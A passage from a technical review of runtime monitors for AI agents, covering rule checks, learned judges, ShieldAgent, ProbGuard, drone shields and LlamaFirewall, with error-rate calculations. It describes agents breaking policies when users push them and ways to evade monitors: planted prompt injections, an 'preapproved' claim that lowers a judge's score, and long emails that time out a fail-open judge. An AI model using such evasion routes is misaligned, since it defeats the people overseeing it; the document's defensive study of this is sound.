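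All five benchmarks with checkable rules for the agent cover narrow jobs, such as airline customer service, where the agent has few tools and it is feasible to write down what must not happen. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has such rules. Benchmarks only show what researchers test, so an airline may have precise refund rules that no benchmark includes.

The researchers then took three benchmarks and asked which requirements ordinary code could enforce. Two of them, $\tau^2$-bench and CAR-bench (for in-car voice assistants), came with written policies. The third, MedAgentBench, tests an assistant for medical records and had no safety policy, so the researchers had language models generate one. After they removed statements that weren't really requirements on the agent, 126 were left:

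| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau^2$-bench | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple checks are enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements (95%). For instance, before an agent cancels a ticket, code can compare the customer's ID with the one on the ticket. The other five, all medical, need temporal logic or a record of where information has flowed.

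Another simple check is to have the software itself ask the user for confirmation. In Agent-C, the agent records the customer's consent, and the rule can't verify whether the customer really gave it. If the software shows the customer a button and waits for a click, "the customer agreed" becomes an exact predicate.

The remaining 33 requirements, or 26%, fall into four groups:

- **Tone and style.** A medical assistant must stay neutral and not offer medical judgements.
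- **No invented information.** An airline agent must not state anything that neither the user nor a tool has provided.
- **Procedures.** The airline agent must obtain the customer's details before the details of the trip. A logic monitor can enforce an order of tool calls, but these steps take place in conversation.
- **Common sense.** The agent must not offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks for it", and someone has to decide what counts as asking.

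Hong and colleagues point out that a developer can sometimes replace a requirement that depends on a learned judge with an exact one. The compensation rule could become "block the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word 'compensation'". This removes the judge's errors, but it also blocks compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

The 74% is a share of requirements, so it doesn't measure how often agents break each one or how much harm results. The researchers also classified the requirements by hand. They implemented only 23 of the 34 enforceable medical requirements, mainly because ten of the other 11 needed expert knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

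### What the simple checks changed

In the last part of the study, agents attempted the tasks with and without the checks. Every agent had the full policy in its prompt. The third column counts runs that broke at least one enforceable requirement:

| Tasks | Agent | Runs with a violation, no checks | Completed, no checks | Completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
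| Airline (50) | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car (100) | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records (300) | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

On 50 further medical tasks, the user tried to talk the agent into breaking a rule, and GPT-5 did so in 62% of runs. GPT-5 broke fewer rules than GPT-4o on the airline tasks, but it still broke rules in one run in five, which is a lot when a few lines of code can enforce them.

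The violation rate with the checks switched on is zero by design, like Agent-C's 100% conformance, and the researchers did not measure it. CAR-bench's own compliance score, which relies partly on a language-model judge, is a more independent measure. It rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

The checks did not reduce task completion in any of the four comparisons. The gains on the car and medical tasks are statistically significant, while those on the airline tasks could be due to chance ($p = 0.18$ for GPT-4o and $p = 1.00$ for GPT-5). The medical gain also depends on the comparison. With the benchmark's original, more generic tools, GPT-5 completed 64% of tasks without checks, which is not significantly below 67%. Hong and colleagues suggest that error messages help because they show the agent what to correct. This fits MENTOR's results, where suggestions seemed to account for much of the improvement.

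The study leaves open how often the agents broke the other 26% of requirements, since the checks can't detect those violations.

### How a judge's errors pass through a rule

Suppose a judge looks for personal data in emails and wrongly flags 2% of the emails that contain none. If the gate blocked every flagged email, it would stop about 200 harmless emails in 10,000. But the rule forbids personal data only in emails to unapproved recipients. If 5% of emails go to such recipients, the share of emails wrongly blocked is about

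$0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001$

or 10 in 10,000. The gate can check the list first and run the judge only on the remaining 5%, which also saves computation.

This assumes the judge is equally accurate on both groups of emails. If it wrongly flags 10% of harmless emails to unapproved recipients, perhaps because people introduce themselves more fully to strangers, the gate blocks 50 in 10,000. The list also doesn't help an employee who writes only to new contacts, because the judge reads every email they send.

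The list of approved recipients does not reduce missed violations, because every violation involves an unapproved recipient and therefore reaches the judge. The rule's miss rate is the same as the judge's.

The predicate's place in the rule determines which of the judge's errors is dangerous. If a rule forbids emailing personal data, a wrong "yes" to "this email contains personal data" blocks a harmless email. In the rule "issue a refund only if the customer asked for one", a wrong "yes" to "the customer asked" lets a violation through. Some predicates appear in both kinds of rule. A bank might forbid its agent from selling anything to distressed customers and allow it to waive fees only for them. Lowering the threshold for "distressed" makes the first rule stricter and the second looser, so each rule needs its own threshold.

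Many policies use several judges and block an action if any of them raises a flag. Ray gives limits on the combined error rates that hold however the judges' errors are related. If $\alpha_i$ is the share of compliant actions that judge $i$ wrongly flags, the combined false-block rate lies between

$\max_i \alpha_i \quad \text{and} \quad \min\left(1, \sum_i \alpha_i\right)$

If a gate blocks every action that any judge flags, three judges that each flag 2% of compliant actions will together block between 2% and 6% of them. When two judges check for the same violation, the gate misses it only if both judges do. If each judge misses 10% of these violations, the pair could miss anywhere from none to 10%. They would miss 1% if their errors were independent, but two judges built on the same language model may well fail on the same emails.

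### Rules that remember

Temporal rules can turn one wrong judgement into a lasting one. Take the rule "once the agent has read personal data, it must send nothing outside the company":

$G(\text{read personal data} \rightarrow G\,\neg\text{send outside})$

The automaton for this rule needs a state in which it blocks all outside messages, and it never leaves that state. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless files and the errors are independent, the chance that an agent which reads 50 harmless files loses its ability to send anything outside is

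$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$

To keep this below 5%, the judge could wrongly flag only about one harmless file in 1,000.

The same memory reduces missed violations. If an agent reads three files with personal data and the judge has an independent 10% chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses all three is 0.1%. Messages that the agent sends between the first file and the second are still protected only if the judge flagged the first file.

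Memory can also cause a monitor to allow actions it should block. In the rule "no refund until the customer has asked for one", a single "yes" from the judge permits refunds for the rest of the session. If the judge wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of messages, there is the same 64% chance that the monitor will wrongly permit refunds when a customer sends 50 messages without asking for one.

A rule that requires several flags is less sensitive to errors. Suppose a service suspends a user after three messages are flagged as abusive rather than one. With the same 2% error rate, the chance of wrongly suspending someone who sends 50 polite messages falls from 64% to about 8%. Requiring several flags works for abuse, which people tend to repeat, but not for leaks of personal data, because the first leak already does the damage.

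For the file rule, a developer could have a person confirm the first flag before the permanent block begins. The developer could instead label every file from the customer database as personal data. This label would accurately record whether a file came from the database, but it would also cover harmless files and miss personal data stored elsewhere.

### Weighted rules: ShieldAgent

Thresholds discard information, since a cutoff of 0.5 turns a judge's probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 into the same "yes". A monitor can instead carry the probabilities through the rule, but the result then depends on how the predicates are related. If one predicate has a probability of 0.7 and another 0.2, the chance that both hold is 0.14 if they are independent, but otherwise could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic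 AI*, stress that independence is a modelling choice. Other methods, such as Markov logic, can represent dependence between predicates.

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, use Markov logic to check the actions of web agents. Despite its name, ShieldAgent has no model of the environment. It is a logic monitor with learned predicates and learned weights on its rules. A language model extracts rules from policy documents, breaks vague ones into checkable parts, and groups the rules by the action they concern. When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent works as follows:

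1. It retrieves the rules for that kind of action.
2. It sets each predicate to true or false by searching the trace, asking small fine-tuned models yes-or-no questions, or calling content-moderation services.
3. It checks each rule and adds up the weights of the rules that hold.
4. It compares the result of acting with the result of not acting.

If $W_1$ is the total weight of the rules that hold when the agent acts and $W_0$ the total when it doesn't, the model gives acting a probability of

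$P(\text{act}) = \dfrac{e^{W_1}}{e^{W_1} + e^{W_0}}$

ShieldAgent allows the action if this probability minus the probability of not acting is at least $\varepsilon$, a threshold the operator chooses. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is $-0.1$. An action that breaks no rule gives a difference of 0, so it passes. If the action breaks one rule of weight 2, the difference is $0.12 - 0.88 = -0.76$, and ShieldAgent blocks it. If the rule's weight is only 0.1, the difference is $-0.05$, and the action passes even though it breaks the rule.

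The weights come from training on actions labelled safe or unsafe. Chen and colleagues introduced them because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and treating every rule as absolute would cause many false alarms. However, the weights soften only the rules, not the predicate readings. If a model wrongly reports that the user gave permission, the rule about permission counts as satisfied at its full weight. Training may reduce the weight of a rule whose predicate is often misread, but then the rule also counts for less when the reading is correct.

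The researchers tested ShieldAgent on their own benchmark, which contains agent runs on six kinds of website, including attacks on the agent's memory and on the web pages it reads. The ranges cover the two kinds of attack:

| Method | Correct safety labels | False alarms | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one question about the whole policy | 73–76% | 7–8% | 6–7 s |
| GPT-4o, one question per rule | 82% | 15–18% | 75–80 s |
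| ShieldAgent | 90–92% | 4–6% | 31–34 s |

When a model is asked about each rule separately, its errors add up. GPT-4o answered about 27 questions per run in the attacks on memory, and a single answer of "violated" flagged the run. If the errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% per question would produce the 18% in the table.

ShieldAgent also did better than the other methods on three existing benchmarks, although the researchers had to add the policies and agent runs to them. The results don't show how much the weights contribute, because ShieldAgent also uses specialised models and tools to read the predicates.

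ShieldAgent's results were weaker in a live test, in which it checked a web agent's actions step by step and gave the agent feedback. The share of completed tasks in which the agent followed the policy rose from 23% to 51% on GitLab, a site for software projects, and from 68% to 81% on a map site. The average across the six sites rose from 45% to 64%. This is a real improvement but far from enforcement, since the agent still broke the policy in more than a third of the tasks it completed.

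### Forecasts of future risk: ProbGuard

ProbGuard, also called Pro2Guard, estimates the probability of a future violation. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three predicates describe the situation: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the ten minutes are up. Each combination of their values is a state.

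ProbGuard counts how often the robot moved from each state to each other state in recorded runs. In the example, the robot made 184 recorded moves from "stove off, in the kitchen" and turned the stove on in 31 of them, so the estimated probability is 17%. The probability of staying safe from state $s$ is then

$P_{\text{safe}}(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, P_{\text{safe}}(s')$

with $P_{\text{safe}} = 0$ in unsafe states. If this falls below a threshold $\theta$, ProbGuard stops the robot or adds a warning to its prompt. A probabilistic shield uses a similar calculation but assumes the best available action at each step. ProbGuard instead assumes that the agent will carry on as it did in the recordings.

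The researchers tested it on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini as the agent:

| Response to a low forecast | Threshold $\theta$ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41% | 59% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29% | 49% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21% | 41% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5% | 20% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 3% | 10% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14% | 48% |

Stopping the agent makes it safe mainly by preventing it from doing its work. Warnings work much better. They lead to half as many unsafe runs as stopping at a threshold of 0.3, and the agent completes almost as many tasks. But the agent can ignore a warning, and one run in seven is still unsafe.

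Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in a simulator. They report warnings up to 38.66 seconds before a violation, using a threshold of 0.7. At that threshold ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so the early warnings are not evidence that it can tell unsafe scenarios from safe ones. At a threshold of 0.3 there were no false alarms, and the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across seven scenarios. In three of them it was under a second, which leaves little time to react when each check takes about a tenth of a second.

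A statistical theorem can bound the error in ProbGuard's forecasts, given enough recorded runs. For a forecast to be within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, the theorem requires 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving models and at least 530 for the household models, which use a stricter version of the bound. The researchers used 30 per scenario, so the bound doesn't cover the models they tested.

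Even with enough runs, the bound assumes that the states capture everything relevant to the future. In the stove example they don't, because a robot that has been out of the kitchen for one minute is in the same state as one that has been out for nine, so both get the same forecast. More predicates could separate the two, but each one can double the number of states. ProbGuard, like ShieldAgent, also treats each predicate as either true or false, so when the car's perception software reports a clear road, the forecast doesn't account for the chance that the report is wrong.

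### Shields with uncertain perception

A shield that allows only actions that are safe in every possible state needs a list of those states. The same kind of conformal calibration that sets a judge's threshold can supply it. For a drone that estimates its position from camera images, a designer can proceed as follows:

1. Collect $n$ images taken at known positions, and record the distance between the estimated and the true position for each.
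2. For 95% coverage, take the $k$-th smallest of these errors, where $k = \lceil 0.95(n+1) \rceil$, rounding up. With 99 images, this is the 95th smallest.
3. In flight, treat every cell within that distance of the estimate as a possible position.
4. Allow only actions that are safe from all of these cells.

If the new image is exchangeable with the old ones, the list contains the true position with a probability of at least 95%.

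In the grid from the previous section, suppose the list is 2C and 3C. Both directions are safe from 2C, but only north is safe from 3C, so the shield allows only north. If the list is 4C and 4D, no action is safe from both cells, because any move from 4C may end in the building. The shield can sometimes shorten the list by using the drone's earlier positions. If the drone was certainly at 3D and then flew east, it must be at 4D, not 4C, and can safely fly north.

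But this reasoning is correct only if the earlier list contained the true position. As with a judge's miss rate, a guarantee for the whole flight needs a stricter target at each step. Stricter targets produce longer lists, which leave the drone fewer permitted moves.

Coverage is also an average over all images. If a tenth of the images are taken beside buildings, 95% coverage overall could mean 98% in open air and only 68% beside buildings, where errors matter most. The designer can calibrate separately for images taken near buildings, but then needs a source other than the camera to determine when the drone is near one.

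Marra and colleagues point out that allowing for uncertainty may make a shield's guarantee probabilistic rather than certain. But this approach deals with the predicate's error directly, whereas ShieldAgent's weights and ProbGuard's forecasts are calculated as if the predicate's output were correct.

### Judging where an instruction came from

For an agent that reads emails and web pages, one of the most important predicates is whether an instruction came from the user or from untrusted content. In Ray's paired test, described earlier, the two versions of each tool call differ only in this respect. The score for each judge is the share of the 123 pairs in which it rated the unauthorised version as riskier, with ties counting as half:

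| Judge's size | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.500 | – |
| 3 billion | 0.561 | 0.533–0.589 |
| 7 billion | 0.967 | 0.939–0.988 |

The smallest judge gave both versions the same score in every pair, so the source had no effect on its scores. The 3-billion-parameter judge never ranked a pair the wrong way round, but it rarely scored the two versions differently, which an operator would need it to do to catch planted instructions.

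The result for the largest judge is encouraging, but the test compares two versions of the same call, while a gate compares each call with a fixed threshold. A judge could rank every pair correctly and still give some authorised payments higher scores than some unauthorised ones. Ray also constructed the pairs by swapping the labels on the two sources, so the score doesn't measure accuracy on natural agent runs, where the agent may combine a user's request with details from a web page.

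Part of this predicate doesn't need a judge, because the software that runs the agent can record exactly which text came from the user and which from a tool. ContrAgent uses such a record to stop calls whose target appeared only in a tool's output. A judge is still useful for deciding whether a user's request, such as "pay the bills in my inbox", covers the payment the agent proposes.

### Which guarantees survive?

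Ray's theorem about enforceable policies assumes that the predicates are correct. If a learned judge supplies one of them, the gate exactly enforces a slightly different rule, such as "never email an unapproved recipient anything that the judge labels as personal data".

Rules that don't use the judge keep their full guarantee. In one of Ray's examples, an attacker adds the claim that an email is "preapproved", which lowers the judge's score enough for the email to pass. The transfer cap and the revocation rule are unaffected because neither depends on that score.

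For rules that do use a judge, a bound on the judge's errors can sometimes become a bound on violations of the rule:

- For the email rule, the chance of letting a violating email through is the judge's miss rate on such emails. The judge's calibration therefore carries over directly, if its calibration set resembled emails to unapproved recipients.
- For "once the agent has read personal data, send nothing outside", a forbidden message can get out only if the judge missed the first file with personal data. The chance of a violation in a run is therefore no higher than the miss rate on those first files.
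- For "no refund until the customer has asked", any wrong "yes" opens the gate. With $n$ messages and a wrong-"yes" rate of $\alpha$, the chance of a wrongly permitted refund can be as high as $n\alpha$. Calibrating the judge on violations in general doesn't limit this, because the relevant error is a wrong "yes" on an ordinary message.

These bounds also require the predicate to mean what the rule's author intended. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because both lead to the same decision, the system can learn to represent pedestrians as red lights and still stop every time it should, so testing only whether it stops correctly would not reveal the error. The error becomes dangerous when someone reuses the predicates in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

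## How are the three arranged in one system, and how are conflicts between them settled?

A deployed system often needs more than one family of monitor, because tracking spending, judging text and predicting a crash are different tasks. Its designers must decide where to place each component, which verdict wins when two disagree, and what happens when a verdict arrives late. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model agents, places safeguards throughout the agent's loop. Filters screen what the agent reads, formal checks test its plans, and shields and permission checks guard its actions. Anomaly detectors then examine the outcome, and logs cover every stage.

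### A backup controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture switches from an unverified controller to a simpler, verified one when a monitor detects that the machine may soon leave the safe region. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) lists this design among the predecessors of its own system for supervising robots.

Aircraft engineers use the same arrangement and call it runtime assurance. In the F-16 fighter, the pilot takes the place of the unverified controller. An automatic system keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take in an emergency pull-up and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If that path comes too close to the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

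The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. *Runtime-Assurance for AI* (De Niz, 2020) uses the term "enforcer" for a component that watches for unsafe actions and replaces them. An enforcer checks only periodically, so its designer has to show that the machine stays in the safe region even if the controller acts unsafely between checks, and that the recovery keeps it there.

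For example, the drone approaching a wall at 10 m/s can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 m to stop. Suppose the enforcer checks every 0.2 seconds and the controller could accelerate at 5 m/s² in between. By the next check, the drone could have travelled 2.1 m and reached 11 m/s, and would then need 12.1 m to stop. The enforcer must therefore take over at any distance below 14.2 m. Checking every 0.1 seconds would reduce this to about 12 m.

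A backup controller is usually easier to build than a shield because the designer has to verify only one way of recovering, but it may intervene sooner. If the backup can only brake, the monitor has to switch to it even when a sharp turn would still have avoided a wall. A system can also stay safe without completing its mission. De Niz divides a drone's flight into waypoints with a safe region around each, and analyses whether the drone can pass safely from one region to the next. The analysis covers progress along the route only for flights without errors.

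### Statistical scores under a temporal rule

A detector that scores single camera frames will sometimes raise an alarm over one odd frame, but a temporal monitor behind it can require the problem to persist. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* describes such a combination for aerospace, where methods for verifying neural networks often provide only weak guarantees. The SYSAI framework does the statistical analysis, and the R2U2 monitor checks temporal and probabilistic properties while the system runs. The paper reports initial results from a case study of a neural network that tracks a centreline.

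The temporal rule can make false alarms much rarer. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of normal frames and the camera takes ten frames a second. If the errors are independent, there is a false alarm every five seconds on average. A rule that waits for three flagged frames in a row would raise one about every three and a half hours.

However, the rule also delays true alarms. A detector that flags half of the bad frames takes two frames on average to flag one, but 14 to flag three in a row. The independence assumption can also fail. A patch of glare can spoil twenty consecutive frames, and then the rule hardly helps.

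### Rules translated before the robot starts

MENTOR and ContrAgent use language models to turn written policies into formal rules before the agent starts work. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) does the same for laboratory robots, whose safety rules are scattered across manuals, protocols and chemical data sheets.

One rule, for example, forbids mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. A language model records the rule in six fields: the type of constraint, the substances, the actions it covers (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition to check, the severity, and the response. A compiler turns this record into a small program, rejecting records with missing fields, unknown substances or conditions it can't handle. In operation, only the compiled programs run. They compare each proposed movement with the current contents of every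 container, and can pass, modify or block it.

Yang and colleagues trained the translator on rules from some sources and tested it on rules from others. Unsafe events occurred in 23.8% of simulated episodes with checks from the trained translator, 39.5% with checks from the same model before training, and 34.2% with simple pattern matching. These figures compare translators, so they don't show how much safer a robot is with a monitor than without one.

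The trained translator was fairly good at finding which actions a rule covers, but it reproduced the exact condition for only 23% of the rules. Some of the other conditions may be harmless rewordings, such as "80 < temp" for "temp > 80". If the translator gets a condition wrong, though, the compiled check will apply that wrong condition every time.

A separate test replayed 100 scenarios, 70 of them unsafe:

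| Source of the checks | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) | Safe scenarios stopped (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 34 | 9 |
| Trained translator | 41 | 7 |
| Correct translations by people | 54 | 4 |

The trained translator's checks missed 29 unsafe scenarios. Translation errors caused 13 of these misses. The other 16 scenarios involved hazards that the six fields cannot express, such as reactions that give off heat, so the checks missed them even with perfect translations.

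In a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the full system reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode and raised the success rate from 10% to 40%. One component alone, a filter on the robot's position, joints and speed similar to a control barrier function, reduced violations to 0.9 without using the chemical rules. All of these tests were run in simulation.

### A fast detector with a slow model behind it

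A large language model can recognise hazards that nobody wrote a rule for, such as burning debris on a drone's landing pad, but it may take too long to answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with AESOP, a system that combines a fast detector, a slow language model and a planner.

The detector uses a small language model to turn a description of the current scene into a list of numbers, $e_t$. It compares this with lists $e_i$ from earlier flights in which the drone was reliable:

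$s(e_t) = -\max_i \dfrac{e_i^\top e_t}{\lVert e_i \rVert\, \lVert e_t \rVert}$

The fraction equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a score of −1 means that the drone has met an equivalent scene before. A higher score means that even the closest earlier scene is different. Each normal scene is scored against all the others, and the operator sets the threshold so that a chosen share of these scores falls below it.

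This check runs 20 times a second on a small onboard computer, which Sinha and colleagues report is 357 times as fast as querying GPT-4 in the cloud. At that ratio, a GPT-4 query would take nearly 18 seconds, during which a drone flying at 10 m/s would travel almost 180 m. In their tests, the fast detector also recognised anomalies better than GPT-4 reasoning step by step.

After an alarm, the slow model decides whether the anomaly matters and, if so, which of several recovery plans the drone should follow, such as landing in a nearby field. Meanwhile, the planner permits only movements that keep the original route and all the recovery plans possible for $K$ time steps, the longest the slow model should take. If the model takes longer, the guarantee no longer holds.

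The comparison with GPT-4 is now dated, but the planning method works with any slow model whose delay has a known limit. Qin and colleagues treat this kind of detector as a complement to their own system, which keeps checking an action after the gate has allowed it. Physical actions take time, so a path that was clear when the gate approved a movement may be blocked two seconds later. In 1,000 simulated trials, the system stopped 96% of unauthorised actions before they began. When conditions changed during an action, 22% of unsafe actions continued, compared with 100% under methods that checked actions only beforehand.

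### Several guards around one agent

Meta uses an arrangement of guards called LlamaFirewall in production. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe three components:

- **PromptGuard 2** is a small classifier that reads users' messages and tool outputs, looking for the typical wording of jailbreaks.
- **AlignmentCheck** is a large language model that compares the agent's reasoning and actions with what the user asked for.
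- **CodeShield** checks code that the agent writes against fixed rules. It is the only one of the three that isn't a learned evaluator.

Suppose an AI travel agent reads a review site where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the user's chat history to another website. PromptGuard may detect the instruction from its wording and remove the page. If it doesn't, AlignmentCheck may detect that the agent has started summarising old chats instead of planning a trip, and stop the agent before it sends anything.

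CodeShield is itself a cascade. A scan of about 60 milliseconds settles 90% of cases, and a deeper analysis of about 300 milliseconds handles the rest, for an average of roughly 90 milliseconds. On a hand-labelled set of code samples, it found 79% of the insecure ones, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the two learned evaluators on recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models:

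| Guards | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

The reduction in attacks is large, but the test was lenient because it counted an attack as stopped if either guard raised a flag at any point in the recording, apparently even after the harmful call. It also used only one style of attack.

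### What a second monitor adds

LlamaFirewall stops the agent if either guard raises a flag. In a cascade such as Constitutional Classifiers++ or AESOP, a second model that takes more compute sees only what the first one flags. If the second model then decides alone, as in a simple cascade, both have to raise a flag before the system intervenes. Compared with a single guard, stopping on either flag misses fewer problems but raises more false alarms, and requiring both flags does the reverse.

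Suppose two monitors look for the same violations. Monitor A has a miss rate of 20% and a false-block rate of 2%, while monitor B has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 3%. If the gate blocks when either fires, then by the limits for several judges in the previous section, it misses between 0% and 10% of violations and wrongly blocks between 3% and 5% of compliant actions. The exact rates depend on how often the two monitors err on the same actions.

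If the gate blocks an action only when both monitors flag it, it misses every violation that either monitor misses, between 20 and 30 out of 100. It wrongly blocks only the compliant actions that both flag, between 0 and 20 out of 1,000.

| The gate blocks when | Miss rate | If independent | False-block rate | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either monitor fires | 0–10% | 2% | 3–5% | 4.9% |
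| Both monitors fire | 20–30% | 28% | 0–2% | 0.06% |

The independent figures hold only if the monitors' errors are independent, but people often quote them as facts about the system. Ray shows that a pair of monitors can have the highest miss rate and the highest false-block rate in their ranges at once, because misses occur on violations and false blocks occur on compliant actions. Blocking when either monitor fires then gives a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 5%. Monitor B alone would give 10% and 3%, so adding monitor A increases false blocks without reducing misses.

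LlamaFirewall reports that, of the attacks that succeeded without guards, PromptGuard missed 43%, AlignmentCheck missed 16%, and the two together missed 10%. Depending on how much their errors overlapped, the pair could have missed anywhere from none to 16%, and independent errors would have given 7%. The guards therefore tend to miss the same attacks, but together they still miss fewer than either does alone.

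The monitors overlapped much less in the successful runs they stopped. PromptGuard stopped 1.5% of the runs that would have completed their task, AlignmentCheck stopped 9.7%, and the pair stopped 10.6%, close to the 11.2% they would have stopped with no overlap. An operator can measure these overlaps only by testing both monitors on the same cases, since they can't be calculated from the monitors' separate error rates.

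### One email and one transfer

The example assistant can combine all three families. Suppose its user manages a block of flats. A plumber who is not on the approved list writes to ask which flat has the leak, and a builder sends a 150-dollar bill for a new lock. The same builder also has a 400-dollar invoice due by midnight, and the assistant can pay each recipient at most 500 dollars per day.

The assistant drafts a reply that mentions "the tenant in flat 4, the one on chemotherapy", and it proposes to pay for the lock. Four components examine these actions:

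| Component | What it sees | Email to the plumber | Transfer to the builder | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message classifier | Incoming messages | Finds no planted instruction | Finds no planted instruction | 19 ms |
| Logic monitor | Tool call, approved list, daily totals, revocation flag | Not approved, so the rule needs a judgement | 150 is below 500, so no rule is broken | 0.2 ms |
| Personal-data judge | Text of the email | Score above the threshold | Does not run | 1 s |
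| Shield | Payments due and room left under the cap | Does not run | Refuses, because 350 would remain and 400 is due | 1 ms |

The classifier's time comes from Chennabasappa and colleagues, who measured the smaller version of PromptGuard on a data-centre chip. The logic monitor's time is close to what Xiao and colleagues measured for ContrAgent. The last two times are assumptions.

The gate blocks the email and returns the reason to the assistant. The assistant removes the description of the tenant and tries again, and the judge's score for the new draft falls below the threshold. Checking the email takes about two seconds because the judge runs twice, while checking the transfer takes about 20 milliseconds. The transfer's fallback is to schedule the lock payment for tomorrow, which leaves enough room under the cap for the invoice.

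The shield is useful here because the user has to pay the invoice on time and stay within the cap. Paying 150 dollars breaks no rule, but it would make it impossible to do both. The shield can prevent that, but it can't make the assistant pay the invoice.

Disagreements in this design are easy to settle because any component can block an action and none can cancel another's block. A transfer above the cap is blocked even if the judge gives it a low score. Averaging the verdicts would be a mistake because the daily total is exact, while the judge's score is an estimate. Constitutional Classifiers++ successfully adds two scores together, but both are uncertain estimates of the same thing.

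The gate also has to handle related actions one at a time. If the builder has already received 450 dollars and the assistant proposes two transfers of 50 at the same moment, two separate checks would each compute a total of 500 and allow the transfer, bringing the actual total to 550. To prevent this, the gate can add each transfer to the total when it approves it, before checking the next one.

### Two shields with no action in common

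Adding reasons to block an action works for the assistant because it can always do nothing, but a drone that has to keep moving may run out of permitted moves. Suppose the drone can fly only north or east, there is no wind, and the grid is open apart from a building in cell 2C and a no-fly zone in cell 3B. One shield keeps the drone away from the building and another keeps it out of the no-fly zone.

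| Drone's position | Building shield allows | No-fly shield allows | Shared actions | Joint shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | north, east | north, east | north, east | north |
| 2A | north, east | north, east | north, east | east |
| 2B | east | north | none | never gets here |

At 2B, north leads into the building and east leads into the no-fly zone. Each shield still has a safe action there, so neither blocks the drone from entering 2B. Once the drone arrives, the shields have no safe action in common.

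A joint shield starts from a single list of unsafe cells that contains both 2C and 3B. Working backwards, it marks 2B as unsafe in the first round because both moves from there end in an unsafe cell. It then blocks "east" at 1B and "north" at 2A. This stops the drone one move earlier, at the last point where it can still avoid the trap.

Running the two shields one after the other doesn't solve the problem and can hide it. Suppose the drone is at 2B and the proposed action is to fly east. The building shield accepts this, the no-fly shield changes it to north, and the drone hits the building. In the opposite order, the no-fly shield changes east to north, the building shield changes it back, and the drone enters the no-fly zone. In both cases, the drone follows the last shield's correction, which nothing has checked. The same can happen with an email if software adds a customer's details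 after the personal-data check. Any component that changes an action should therefore run before the checks or send the changed action through them again.

Joint shields take more computation because the sizes of the separate shields' models can multiply. If one shield has to remember 10 situations and another 20, the joint shield may need to remember 200 for every position of the drone. When that is too many, designers can rank the rules instead, for example by letting the drone enter a no-fly zone rather than hit a building. The ranking determines which rule the drone breaks at 2B, but it doesn't keep the drone from reaching 2B, as a joint shield would.

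### Late verdicts and failed monitors

When a monitor doesn't respond in time, the gate can either fail open, allowing the action, or fail closed, blocking it. Suppose monitor B, with its miss rate of 10% and false-block rate of 3%, times out on 1% of actions at random. Failing open raises the miss rate to 10.9%, and failing closed raises the false-block rate to about 4%.

These small differences are misleading if someone can cause the delay. An attacker who knows that very long emails make the judge time out can get every such email through a gate that fails open. Failing closed is therefore the better choice for most emails and payments.

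For a moving machine, neither choice is enough. A drone that receives no command at all may crash, so something has to supply a safe one. De Niz's solution is to reserve time for this. If the drone needs a command within a deadline $D$, and the trusted fallback needs at most $R_\kappa$ to produce one, then the ordinary controller's response time $R_g$ must satisfy

$R_g \le D - R_\kappa$

If the deadline is 100 milliseconds and the fallback needs 15, the controller has 85 milliseconds. If it hasn't finished by then, a trusted timer starts the fallback, so the drone still receives a safe command by the deadline.

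A monitor that only raises alarms can fail without anyone noticing, because it is silent both when it has crashed and when it has nothing to flag. The usual remedy is to have the monitor send a regular signal while it is running, and to treat a missing signal as an alarm. The operator can also occasionally send it a harmless test case that it should flag.

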